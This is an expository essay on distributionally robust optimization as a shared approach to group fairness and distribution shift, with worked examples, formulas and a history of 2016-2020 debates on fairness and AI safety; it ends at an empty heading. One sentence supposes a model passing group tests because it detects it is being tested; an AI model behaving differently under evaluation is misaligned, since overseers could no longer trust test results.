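# Distributionally robust optimization as a link between group fairness and distribution shift

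## Average accuracy, groups and changing data

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a machine learning model to do as well as possible in the worst case across a chosen set of data distributions it might encounter, whereas standard training aims for the best average performance on the available data. Researchers have applied DRO to two problems that are usually discussed separately. One is group fairness, where a model works well for most people but badly for a minority. The other is distribution shift, where a model works well on data like its training data but badly once the data change. Much of this work dates from 2018 to 2020, when other researchers were arguing that AI ethics and AI safety share technical problems. DRO is a good way to test that argument because what group fairness and distribution shift have in common can be written as a formula.

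### How an average hides a group

A model here is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and predicts a label, such as the species in the photograph or whether the applicant will repay. The loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction is. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Standard training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples.

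A group is any part of the data that someone has reason to track separately, such as the people of one ethnicity or all the photographs of seabirds taken inland. A group label records which group an example belongs to. ERM does not use these labels, and each group counts towards the average in proportion to its size. If one group supplies 95% of the examples and another 5%, one extra point of accuracy on the large group raises the average as much as 19 extra points on the small one.

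Suppose a model is right 98% of the time on a group that makes up 95% of the data, and 40% of the time on a second group that makes up the other 5%. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 40, or 95.1%, which looks excellent. If the model is then used where the two groups are equally common, and its accuracy within each group stays the same, the average falls to 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 40, or 69%. If the second group makes up four-fifths of the new population, the average is 51.6%. In general, when the first group has a share *p* of the data, average accuracy is 40 + 58*p* percent, which is never below 40%.

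That 40% is the model's worst-group accuracy, its accuracy on the group where it does worst. If the groups are groups of people, it measures unfairness in the sense of how badly the model serves the worst-served group. Overall accuracy also cannot fall below 40%, however the mix of the two groups changes, as long as accuracy within each group stays the same.

Gaps like this occur in practice. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image model that reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, but 60.0% on its worst group. The stakes are higher for the face-search software that British police have used on their national database. According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, tests at a lower setting found a false-positive rate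 of 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, with particularly many false matches for Black women. In a news report held by the AI Incident Database, the Home Office says it has since bought an algorithm with no statistically significant bias. Testers who recorded only ethnicity would have missed the result for Black women, so the gaps a test can find depend heavily on how the groups are defined.

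A model often fails a small group because it has learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in all the conditions where people use the model. Sagawa and colleagues give the example of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. In a widely used training set for this task, the contradicting sentences tend to contain words like "never", a side effect of how paid crowd workers wrote them. A model that treats "never" as a sign of contradiction will be right most of the time, but it will do badly on contradictions without a negation word and on sentences that contain a negation word but don't contradict the other sentence. If each combination of label and negation word counts as a group, the spurious correlation shows up as low worst-group accuracy. Misreading such a sentence does nobody an injustice, but worst-group accuracy is calculated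 the same way when the groups are demographic.

### What can change between training and use

Researchers classify shifts in data by what changes and what stays the same. The table's medical examples of covariate, label and concept shift come from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026). The other two rows follow *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of data sets for testing models on realistic shifts.

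| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of the groups | The data within each group | Satellite images of Africa are a larger share in use than in training |
| Covariate shift | The distribution of inputs | The relation of label to input | A model trained on younger patients meets older ones |
| Label shift | How common each label is | What inputs with a given label look like | A disease is more common at the new hospital but has the same symptoms |
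| Concept shift | The relation of label to input | The distribution of inputs | A new treatment protocol changes how similar patients fare |
| Domain generalization | The environment, which supplied no training data | Only some resemblance to the training environments | A tumour detector goes to a hospital whose slides it never saw |

Strictly speaking, domain generalization is a task, that of doing well in the new environment. The categories also overlap. If the groups are the labels, such as "ill" and "healthy", then a change in their proportions is label shift. If the group can be determined from the input, such as a patient's recorded age band, then a change in proportions is covariate shift. But covariate shift can also introduce kinds of data that were missing from the training set, rather than a change in proportions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous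 Systems* (2025) gives the example of a camera system trained only on daytime images and then used at night.

Koh and colleagues define this last distinction precisely. They treat all data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions, each with its own fixed distribution. In subpopulation shift, every domain in the test data also appears in the training data, and only the proportions differ. In domain generalization, the training and test data share no domains. Researchers typically measure performance under subpopulation shift by the worst domain, so a land-use classifier that scores 55.3% on satellite images of the Americas and 32.8% on images of Africa is rated at 32.8%. For domain generalization, they typically measure average error on the new domains.

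The floor from the 95/5 example holds for subpopulation shift but may not hold for other kinds of shift. A model can be less accurate at a hospital that supplied no training data than at any hospital that did. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical but plausible case in which a sepsis prediction model fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently there and try the standard correction, which is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new patients. This hardly helps, because the second hospital uses different monitors that give different readings for the same patient, and the measurements needed to be recalibrated. Butler and colleagues add that in healthcare, several kinds of shift occur together more often than one occurs alone, so a guarantee against changes in the mix of groups will often cover only part of what goes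 wrong.

### Equal treatment and the worst-off group

Worst-group accuracy is one measure of fairness, but most of the standards fairness researchers use are parity criteria, which require some statistic to be equal across groups.

Demographic parity requires the decision to be independent of the group, so a bank would approve the same share of men as of women. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires this independence only among people with the same true outcome. Among people who would repay, men and women must have the same chance of getting a loan, and the same must hold among people who would default. Calibration within groups applies to scores. If a model gives a set of people a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% of those in each group should repay.

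One of these criteria can hold while others fail, even in a small example. Sharan (2025) uses an admissions case in *CSCI 699*, a university course, in which 100 people apply from each of two groups. The first group has 80 qualified applicants, of whom 60 get in, along with 5 of the 20 unqualified. The second has 40 qualified applicants, of whom 30 get in, along with 15 of the 60 unqualified. Equalized odds holds because 75% of the qualified and 25% of the unqualified get in from each group. Demographic parity fails because 65% of the first group get in but only 45% of the second. Of those admitted, 92% are qualified in the first group and only 67% in the second, which is the kind of mismatch that calibration rules out.

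No admissions rule would remove the conflict altogether. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score calibrated within each group can give qualified people the same average score in both groups, and likewise for unqualified people, only if prediction is perfect or the groups contain the same proportion of qualified people. Hardt and colleagues point out that demographic parity permits a lender to choose carefully in one group and at random in another, so long as it approves the same percentage of each. It also forbids even a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates.

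Minimax fairness starts from a different question. It prefers the model whose worst-off group has the lowest loss, even if the groups end up unequal. In symbols, if ε<sub>k</sub>(h) is the average loss of model h on group k, the standard asks for

$$\min_{h}\ \max_{k}\ \varepsilon_k(h).$$

In the admissions case, both groups have an error rate of 25%. The rule meets a minimax standard if no other available rule could bring both rates below that.

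The main argument for this standard is that parity allows a developer to make predictions worse for one group without improving them for any other. In the 95/5 example, a developer could equalize accuracy by spoiling the predictions for the large group until they too were right only 40% of the time. Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains that strict egalitarians, who value equality for its own sake, can accept it. It is harder to defend in medicine, or in predicting which children are at risk of harm. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) shows that a minimax model is never worse for any group than a model with equal errors. If every group has error *e* under the equal model, no group can have an error above *e* under the minimax model, because the minimax model has the smallest largest group error of all the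 models available.

The minimax standard neither rewards nor forbids making the large group's predictions worse, since the worst-off group stays at 40% either way. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) therefore adds the condition that no other available model may be at least as good for every group and better for one. A minimax model can also leave a large disparity when one group is harder to predict, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks the disparity itself is wrong. The paper leaves policymakers to decide whether to require equal risks and shows how to convert its model into one that has them, though this makes some groups worse off.

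The difference between the two families matters for the link with distribution shift. Parity in accuracy limits only the gap between groups, so a model that is right 40% of the time for every group passes. Minimax fairness aims to make accuracy in the worst group as high as possible, and average accuracy can't fall below that group's accuracy when only the mix of groups changes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Change is Hard*, a large comparison of methods for subpopulation shift, that training for the worst group and minimax fairness are the same objective when the groups are demographic.

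### The general formula

DRO puts all of this into one expression:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, ℓ the loss on an input x with label y, and Q a distribution from which the examples might come. The uncertainty set 𝒬 contains every distribution the developer wants to protect against. One can read the formula as a game in which the developer picks a model, and then an adversary who knows the model picks the distribution in 𝒬 that maximizes the model's expected loss. The developer should pick the model for which this maximum is smallest.

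The idea comes from operations research. In 1958, Herbert Scarf asked how much stock a newsvendor should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand, as Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann recount in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024). Researchers in statistical learning had also taken up the idea by 2019, when Rahimian and Mehrotra published their review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

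The effect of DRO depends on which distributions are in the set. If the set contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as ERM. If it contains every mixture of some labelled groups, the adversary puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, because a weighted average of group losses cannot exceed the largest of them. This version is called group DRO, and in the 95/5 example its adversary sets *p* to zero. A developer without group labels can instead use all distributions within some distance of the training data, such as a chi-squared ball. This set includes the distribution of any sufficiently large minority, even one that nobody has identified.

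Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very general set can make a model too pessimistic, because training then prepares it for distributions that will never occur. If the set includes every possible weighting of the training examples, the adversary can put all the weight on the one with the highest loss, which may well be mislabeled. A narrow set can leave out distributions that do occur. For the police software, a set built from ethnicity alone would let a good result for Black men offset a bad one for Black women. And however the developer draws the groups, a set made of their mixtures will not include data from a hospital whose monitors give different readings for the same patient.

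## The claim that one method could serve fairness and safety, 2016 to 2020

DRO treats a neglected minority and a changed population the same way, as distributions on which a model might do badly. Between 2016 and 2020, several researchers argued that work on fairness and work on safety had something in common, but they meant different things by this. The formal version of the claim is that group fairness and robustness to distribution shift are, under certain conditions, the same mathematical problem. The practical version is that one training method improves both in real systems. The safety version is that progress on the shared problem also helps with risks from advanced AI, meaning systems far more capable than those of the time.

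Evidence for one reading of the claim is not necessarily evidence for another. The mathematics could be right even if the training method worked badly, and the method could work well on loan data and medical images without helping anyone control a much more capable system.

### The formal reading

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) gave an early version of the formal link. Varshney, a researcher at IBM, defined safety as minimizing both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when they are unknown because of missing information that could in principle be obtained. ERM reduces risk but not this uncertainty, because it assumes that the training examples come from the distribution on which the model will be used. Varshney thought this mattered most in medical diagnosis,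 loan approval and prison sentencing, where mistakes do real harm and the training data may not represent the people concerned. Varshney considered ERM good enough for choosing the top story on a news site.

One of Varshney's remedies is a safety reserve, the equivalent of making a boiler's wall thicker than it needs to be. Suppose the developer does not know some condition *u*, such as how common each label will be in use. A robust developer picks the model *h* with the smallest value of

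$$\max_{u}\ \big[R(h,u) - R^*(u)\big],$$

where R(h,u) is the model's expected loss under that condition and R\*(u) is the lowest expected loss anyone could have achieved by knowing *u* in advance. Varshney's reserve for fairness is a limit on how much more harm the model does to a protected group than to everyone else. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, suggest a maximum ratio of 5/4.

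These are two different formulas under one heading. The limit on the ratio is close to a parity criterion, and a model that errs on 40% of one group and 50% of the other meets it. The formula for unknown conditions takes the worst case, as DRO does, but measures loss relative to the best achievable loss. Varshney acknowledges the difference, calling the fairness version "a different sort of safety factor".

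The researchers who developed DRO for machine learning made a stronger connection. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, put hidden subpopulations, covariate shifts and changes over time into a single objective. Their uncertainty set is of the kind that needs no group labels, defined by distance from the training data. The guarantee follows from what a maximum is. For every distribution Q in the set 𝒬,

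$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]\ \le\ \max_{Q' \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q'}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

The right-hand side limits how badly a speech recognizer can do on any distribution Q in the set. If the set contains both the speech of people with a minority accent and next year's recordings, the same guarantee covers both.

*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020), which Duchi wrote with Hashimoto and Namkoong, is even more explicit. Its method guarantees a uniform level of performance across subpopulations "by hedging against unseen covariate shifts". It considers a narrower set of distributions, since only the distribution of inputs may change, and the set covers every subpopulation above a chosen size. The paper notes that even this set can be too conservative if only some features of the inputs are likely to shift. Hashimoto's research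 summary *Distributional Robustness for Uniform Performance*, from about 2020, describes the result as an exact correspondence between uniform performance on subpopulations and a DRO problem. Later researchers took the idea for granted. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022) correctly describes testing a model on a single subgroup as "an extreme version of subgroup shift", since that subgroup becomes the whole population.

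The guarantee limits the loss, but the limit may be high. Duchi and Namkoong also point out that for a shift other than the worst one in the set, DRO may do no better than ERM. Suppose a robust model is right 85% of the time on the large group from the earlier example and 70% on the small one, while the standard model is right 98% and 40% of the time. The robust model is more accurate overall only if the large group makes up less than about 70% of the population. At the group's original share of 95%, the robust model scores 84% and the standard model 95%. A developer who expects the population to stay roughly as it is would give up 11 points of accuracy to protect against a shift that may not happen.

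The formal reading also covers only minimax fairness, not the parity criteria. It is a mathematical result and doesn't depend on experiments, but later work can still show how widely it applies. Proofs that extend it to other fairness criteria, or to environments that supplied no training data, would make it more important. It would matter less if most real shifts lie outside the sets that DRO can handle, or if a set wide enough to include them gives a limit on the loss that is too high to be useful. Cases where a model meets a fairness criterion other than minimax in one population but violates it in another would show that meeting such a criterion doesn't guarantee robustness.

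### The practical reading

Several of the same researchers expected the shared mathematics to be useful. Duchi and Namkoong say uniformly good performance is important for "safety- and fairness-critical systems", citing medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles, criminal justice and credit. They report that DRO often did better in their experiments on difficult subpopulations and under covariate shift, usually with a moderate loss of average performance. They also describe the choice of distance and radius as an important open question. This is a serious gap for developers because these choices determine which groups the model protects and which distribution shifts it protects against.

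Hashimoto traces both problems to one cause, writing that training for average loss produces "unfair and brittle models". The summary then lists two results of the techniques: language models that perform well under substantial distribution shifts, and training procedures that allocate predictive power more fairly to minority groups. These results come from separate papers, published in 2019 and 2018 respectively. They suggest that DRO can be adapted to either problem, but they don't show that one trained model can address both.

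Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) make the clearest claim that one method can provide both fairness and robustness. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, they use DRO to protect minority groups without group labels. They add in their discussion that the algorithm also induces distributional robustness, "which can be viewed as a benefit in and of itself".

In the same discussion, Hashimoto and colleagues call their approach unsuitable for high-stakes fairness applications such as loans, criminality and admissions, because the group that DRO protects may not be the demographic group that has suffered discrimination. Namkoong co-wrote both this paper and the one that gives criminal justice and credit as reasons to want uniform performance. The two positions are compatible, since a lender might want a model that performs evenly and still need another method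 to prevent discrimination. But the claim that one method could serve both fairness and safety in practice is then weakest in some of the cases where fairness matters most.

Two meanings of robustness also conflict. Statisticians often call a method robust if it ignores corrupted examples, but DRO gives more weight to examples with high loss, which can include corrupted ones. An attacker could insert bad data that looks just like data from a badly served minority. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can be fair to unknown groups and also resist such attacks, so "robustness" in the practical reading has to mean robustness to distribution shift.

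Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist and an author of the 2018 fairness paper, also combined the two aims in a description of his research. Schmidt Sciences' 2022 profile, *Percy Liang*, lists making machine learning "more robust, fair, and interpretable" as one of his goals. This supports the idea that the aims belong together, but a researcher can pursue all three without expecting one method to achieve them.

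The best evidence for the practical reading would come from training one model and testing it on both problems. Compared with an equally tuned model from standard training, it would have to be more accurate for the worst-served demographic group and perform better on data from a new place or time. Evidence against the reading would be an advantage that disappeared in a fair comparison, or gains for the worst group in the old population that did not carry over to the new one. Success on photographs of birds would show that the optimization can work, but it would be weak evidence about fairness to people. If the method needed labels for the same groups that later changed in size, it would be of little use to a developer who didn't know what was going to change.

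### The safety reading

By 2016, AI safety researchers already regarded distribution shift as one of their problems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed robustness to distributional shift as one of five research problems about accidents, which they defined as harmful results that a system's designer did not intend or expect. Their running example is a cleaning robot that has learned to use harsh materials on factory floors and would cause a lot of harm by using them in an office. They wanted a model in a new setting to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly. DRO is aimed at the first goal but does not ensure the second, because a model with a low worst-case loss may still be confident when it is wrong.

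Amodei and colleagues review several approaches to distribution shift. The closest to group DRO is to train on several distributions in the hope that a model that works on all of them will also work on a new one. They stress that developers should then test the model on distributions substantially different from any in training. They also discuss optimizing worst-case performance, but as a way to let a learning agent explore without doing damage, which they treat as a separate problem from shift.

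"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists fairness near its end as a related topic, along with privacy, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Amodei and colleagues write that "fruitful intersection is likely to exist" between these topics and their own. That is a reason to look for a link between fairness and distribution shift, but they don't say what the two might share or propose DRO as the link.

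"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggests one experiment that is close to the later fairness work. The experiment would train a speech recognizer on standard recordings and test whether its uncertainty estimates are accurate on noisy or accented speech. Two years later, Hashimoto and colleagues opened their paper with speech recognizers that make more errors on minority accents. The 2016 paper treats the failure as an accident under distribution shift, while Hashimoto and colleagues treat it as unfairness. The two papers overlap here, though the example is an ordinary speech recognizer rather than advanced AI.

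Varshney's definition of safety was broad enough to include both views. The 2016 paper says that machine learning systems may need safety engineering whether they are simply tools or will soon surpass human abilities. In a later talk published by the Carnegie Council, Varshney proposed a common framework for fairness, robustness and interpretability. He asked the audience whether safety and ethics are the same thing, and ended the talk by asking again without answering.

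The essays that tried to reconcile the two research communities were mostly about priorities and cooperation. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2018) argued that work on problems such as algorithmic bias competed very little with work on superintelligence for funding or talent. Krakovna named interpretability (the study of how models reach their outputs) and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail) as technical problems relevant to both, but did not name DRO. Protecting a model against adversarial examples is also a worst-case problem, but the adversary alters individual inputs, while the adversary in group DRO changes the mix of groups.

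Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) made a similar case for cooperation in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They write in the abstract that present research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on immediate problems could benefit from forecasting by those focused on the long term. These reasons for the two communities to pay attention to each other would hold even if they shared no algorithm.

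Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the division between near-term and long-term AI concerns was confused. They replaced it with four questions of degree: how advanced the AI systems are, how far in the future their impacts lie, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme they are. They added that injustices perpetuated by current algorithms could have lasting and irreversible effects on inequality, so a fairness problem can be long-term even if AI does not advance. They named no technical method that would serve both fairness and safety.

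A grant provides a more direct connection. *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) describes a project that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, supported through its AI safety grants, with a recommended amount of $255,160. Liang proposed, among other things, using minimax optimization to learn models suitable for any target distribution within a "safe" family, which is DRO, though the proposal did not call it that. The proposal's examples of changing conditions include failed sensors, new user preferences and natural disasters. DRO therefore appeared in an AI safety proposal before the 2018 fairness paper, but as a way to handle changed conditions.

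In May 2017 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy recommended a larger grant to Stanford, $1,337,600 over four years, for Liang and three graduate students to work on AI safety and alignment. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* lists four topics from which he initially planned to choose:

- robustness against adversarial attacks
- verification of how developers implement machine learning systems
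- models that know what they don't know
- the use of natural language to specify goals

The four topics on the list include neither DRO nor fairness. According to Open Philanthropy, Liang thought general principles from this work were reasonably likely to be relevant to catastrophic risks from advanced AI, although that impact would be much harder to evaluate. His view resembles the safety reading, but it concerns those four topics. Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems were most promising and chose to keep his research directions relatively open.

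The 2018 fairness paper acknowledges funding from "an Open Philanthropy Project Award". This may be the 2017 grant, since Liang is an author and the timing fits, but the acknowledgement gives no title or date to confirm it. Earlier in 2018, Krakovna had written that funders such as Open Philanthropy would be unlikely to support safety work that doesn't generalize to advanced systems. A grant with open research directions is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy expected fairness research to generalize in this way, because the funder may simply have trusted the researcher.

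Amodei and colleagues treated distribution shift as a safety problem, and the DRO researchers treated distribution shift and group fairness as one mathematical problem. Combining these views leads to the claim that fairness research with DRO helps make advanced AI safe, though none of these researchers stated it outright. The inference is flawed because "distribution shift" changes meaning between the two views. For the cleaning robot, it means a place unlike any in training, while for much of DRO it means a new weighting of kinds of data that the model has already seen.

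Andrew Critch doubted that even general progress on distribution shift would do much to prevent AI from causing human extinction. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) scores research areas by how much they help with this, giving out-of-distribution robustness 1 out of 10 and interpretability 8. It treats fairness as a separate area. Robustness scored low because Critch expected progress on it to mostly help companies put AI into use sooner. If that is right, a better DRO method could make each system more reliable without making advanced AI safer overall.

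The safety reading would gain support if DRO reduced the failures that AI safety researchers study in capable models, such as pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and kept doing so as models became more capable. It would lose support if those failures arose mainly in situations that no reweighting of the training data could represent, if a model behaved well in every tested group because it detected that it was being tested, or if developers reduced these failures with methods that did not draw on fairness research.

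## Protecting groups that are not labelled, from 2018

Training a model for the worst-off group usually requires knowing who belongs to it, but often nobody has recorded this. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, religion, national origin or sex, except for purposes such as testing compliance with fair-lending rules, as Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) note in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*. A speech recognizer receives recordings without accent labels. Hashimoto and colleagues designed their 2018 method for this situation. The developer needs to know only the size of the smallest group worth protecting, not who belongs to each group or how many groups there are.

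Their paper also connects fairness to distribution shift more directly than a shared formula does. The model itself changes the population, because people it serves badly stop using it, whereas in most work on distribution shift the population changes for reasons unrelated to the model.

### How a fair start becomes unfair

Hashimoto and colleagues imagine a service that a company retrains in rounds on data from its current users. If λ<sub>k</sub> is the expected number of users from group k, then

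$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k.$$

R<sub>k</sub> is the group's average loss under the current model, ν is the share of users who stay at that loss, and b<sub>k</sub> is the number of new users. With ERM, a group that gets worse service loses users, so it makes up less of the next training set and has less weight in the next average loss.

This can happen even if both groups start out equal. Suppose the service has to estimate a single number, the right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, and the loss is the squared error. With equal groups, ERM picks 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. If the share of users who stay is e<sup>−loss</sup>, about 37% of each group stays. If chance then brings the second group to 51% of users, the estimate moves to 0.02. That group's loss falls to 0.96 and the other's rises to 1.04. After the next departures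 and arrivals, the second group makes up 51.1% of users. Its lead grows by about 10% per round at first, and eventually the estimate is close to 1 and of little use to the first group.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, in general, a balanced start is unstable if a small change in the mix of users changes the groups' losses enough, given how readily users leave. If the loss is the absolute error, ERM jumps to the larger group's answer as soon as the groups differ in size, and no retention function can keep them balanced.

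The argument applies to services that people can leave. Defendants cannot opt out of a court's risk tool, so the feedback loop would need another cause there.

### The chi-squared ball

The proposed remedy is to use DRO in every round, with an uncertainty set wide enough to include each group. Hashimoto and colleagues measure the distance of a distribution Q from the training distribution P by the chi-squared divergence,

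$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}-1\right)^{2}\right],$$

where dQ/dP is how many times more common an example is under Q than under P. The chi-squared ball of radius *r* contains every reweighting of the training data with a divergence of at most *r*.

A short proof shows how large the ball must be. Let P<sub>k</sub> be the distribution of a group that makes up a share α of the population, and let L = dP<sub>k</sub>/dP. Because the group is part of the population, no example can be more than 1/α times as common in the group as in the whole, so L ≤ 1/α. The average of L under P is 1. Therefore

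$$D(P_k\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P[L^2]-1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[L]-1 \;=\; \frac{1}{\alpha}-1.$$

A ball of radius 1/α − 1 thus contains every group with a share of at least α. The robust risk is the highest average loss of any distribution in the ball, so it is at least as high as the average loss of each of these groups.

The bound is exact when the group's examples don't overlap with anyone else's. A group with a 20% share is then at a distance of 4, and one with a 5% share is at a distance of 19. Hashimoto and colleagues use a radius of (1/α − 1)², which gives 16 and 361. For groups of up to half the population, a ball of this radius still contains the group, so their guarantee holds but is looser than necessary. For larger groups, the radius is too small. With a share of 80%, it is 0.0625, while the group can be at a distance of 0.25. This doesn't matter in practice because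 they set the radius by the smallest group, which can't be more than half of the total.

Searching through every distribution in the ball would be slow, but the robust risk has an equivalent form, its dual, that needs only the training distribution:

$$R(\theta;r)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\sqrt{1+r}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta;Z)-\eta)_+^2\big]}+\eta\Big\}.$$

Z is an example, and the subscript + replaces negative numbers with zero. Examples whose loss ℓ is below the threshold η therefore contribute nothing, and each of the others contributes the square of the amount by which its loss exceeds η. A developer can treat η as a hyperparameter and train a neural network in the usual way to minimize the average of (ℓ − η)<sub>+</sub>².

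The constant in front depends on how the divergence is defined, so the same radius can mean different things in different papers. Duchi and Namkoong include a factor of ½ in the definition, which gives a constant of √(1 + 2ρ) for a radius ρ. Hashimoto and colleagues leave out the ½ but use the constant that goes with it, √(1 + 2(1/α − 1)²). This has the same effect as doubling the radius, so the guarantee is again valid but looser.

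The guarantee lasts only if the robust risk stays low enough in each round that no group's share falls below α. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient under their retention model, but acknowledge that it is hard to verify in practice.

### Simulated and real users

Their simulation has two groups, and the best linear classifier for one group is only 50% accurate on the other. A compromise classifier works well for both groups, and ERM starts near it. On most runs, however, the minority group's accuracy under ERM dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds, while DRO kept it at around 80%. In a separate test of group imbalance, DRO still got 75% accuracy on a minority that made up only 1% of the data.

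The second test used a text autocomplete system and 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. Hashimoto and colleagues trained ten systems, one with ERM and one with DRO for each of five mixes of the two dialects. They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to retype ten tweets with the help of one system. The workers reported how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. Each combination of system and dialect had 50 workers, for a total of 1,000.

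The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight decrease for the majority. The workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference the training loss did not capture. The evidence is indirect because workers typed tweets in a dialect assigned to them, and because departures from the service were only simulated, since a full online experiment would have cost too much.

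### When high losses do not belong to one group

Suppose 20% of examples have a loss of 1.0 and the rest have 0.2. The average loss is 0.36. To protect every group that makes up at least 20% of the examples, the developer sets the radius to 4. The adversary can then put all the weight on the high-loss examples, because that distribution is at a distance of exactly 4, and the robust risk is 1.0. The dual gives the same answer. For any threshold η between 0.2 and 1, the first term is √5 × √(0.2(1 − η)²) = 1 − η, and adding η gives 1.

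If the 20% are one group, such as speakers with a minority accent, then 1.0 is that group's average loss. If there are instead five groups of equal size, each with a high loss on a fifth of its examples, every group has an average loss of 0.36. The robust risk is still 1.0, almost three times the highest group average, because it depends only on how many examples have each loss and not on which groups those examples belong to.

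The high-loss examples could also be mislabeled. The robust risk would again be 1.0, and training would concentrate on fitting the wrong labels. Hashimoto and colleagues left this outlier problem open.

Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using the method for loans or admissions for a similar reason. A lender might want to protect an ethnic minority, but its model might do worst on self-employed applicants of every ethnicity, because their incomes vary from month to month. DRO would then improve predictions for the self-employed, and the minority might gain nothing. They add that fairness is fundamentally a causal question, so a method that uses only observed losses can address limited aspects of it.

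### The worst-off fraction

The chi-squared ball also contains distributions that could not be a group of the chosen size. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that originated in finance, leaves these out. Its uncertainty set contains exactly the distributions that could describe a subpopulation with a share of at least α. Duchi and Namkoong give the resulting robust risk as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta;Z)-\eta)_+\big]+\eta\Big\},$$

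which is simply the average loss of the worst-off fraction α.

In the example, both measures give 1.0 when α is 20%. If the smallest group has a 40% share, half of the worst-off 40% have a loss of 1.0 and half have a loss of 0.2, so CVaR is 0.60. The chi-squared ball gives 0.75 with the exact radius of 1.5 and 0.84 with the squared radius of 2.25. CVaR is never higher than the chi-squared figure, because its set of distributions lies inside the ball. But a tighter bound does not guarantee better training, and Hashimoto and colleagues report that the chi-squared ball outperformed other divergence balls in their experiments.

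Duchi and Namkoong prove that, at least in simple cases, DRO can find the best model for the worst-off group without knowing who is in it. Suppose 90% of people have values scattered around 0 and 10% around 10, and the task is to estimate one number for everyone with squared error. ERM gives 1, while the fairest estimate in the minimax sense is 5. As α shrinks from 1 towards 0, the CVaR estimate moves from 1 to 5. They prove a similar result for linear regression. They show that DRO and ERM have the same solution when a single linear model is right for everyone and the noise is well behaved, so DRO helps only if groups need different predictions.

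Protecting against more extreme reweightings requires more data. Duchi and Namkoong consider a family of divergences with a parameter *k*. The chi-squared divergence has *k* = 2, and smaller values allow the adversary more extreme weights. With *n* training examples, the excess robust risk shrinks roughly as *n*<sup>−1/2</sup> for *k* = 2 but as *n*<sup>−1/3</sup> for *k* = 1.5, so halving it takes about four times as much data in the first case and eight times in the second. No other method could do substantially better in the worst case.

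In one simulation, they trained classifiers on 100 examples and then gradually rotated the true relation between inputs and labels, which is a form of concept shift. ERM did best without rotation, and the most robust setting did best when the rotation was large.

To choose the radius and *k* without group labels, they suggest splitting the data into fifths by outcome and picking the settings that do best on the held-out fifth where the model performs worst. This worked well in simulation, but it relies on the outcome being a reasonable stand-in for the unknown groups.

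### The objection from classification

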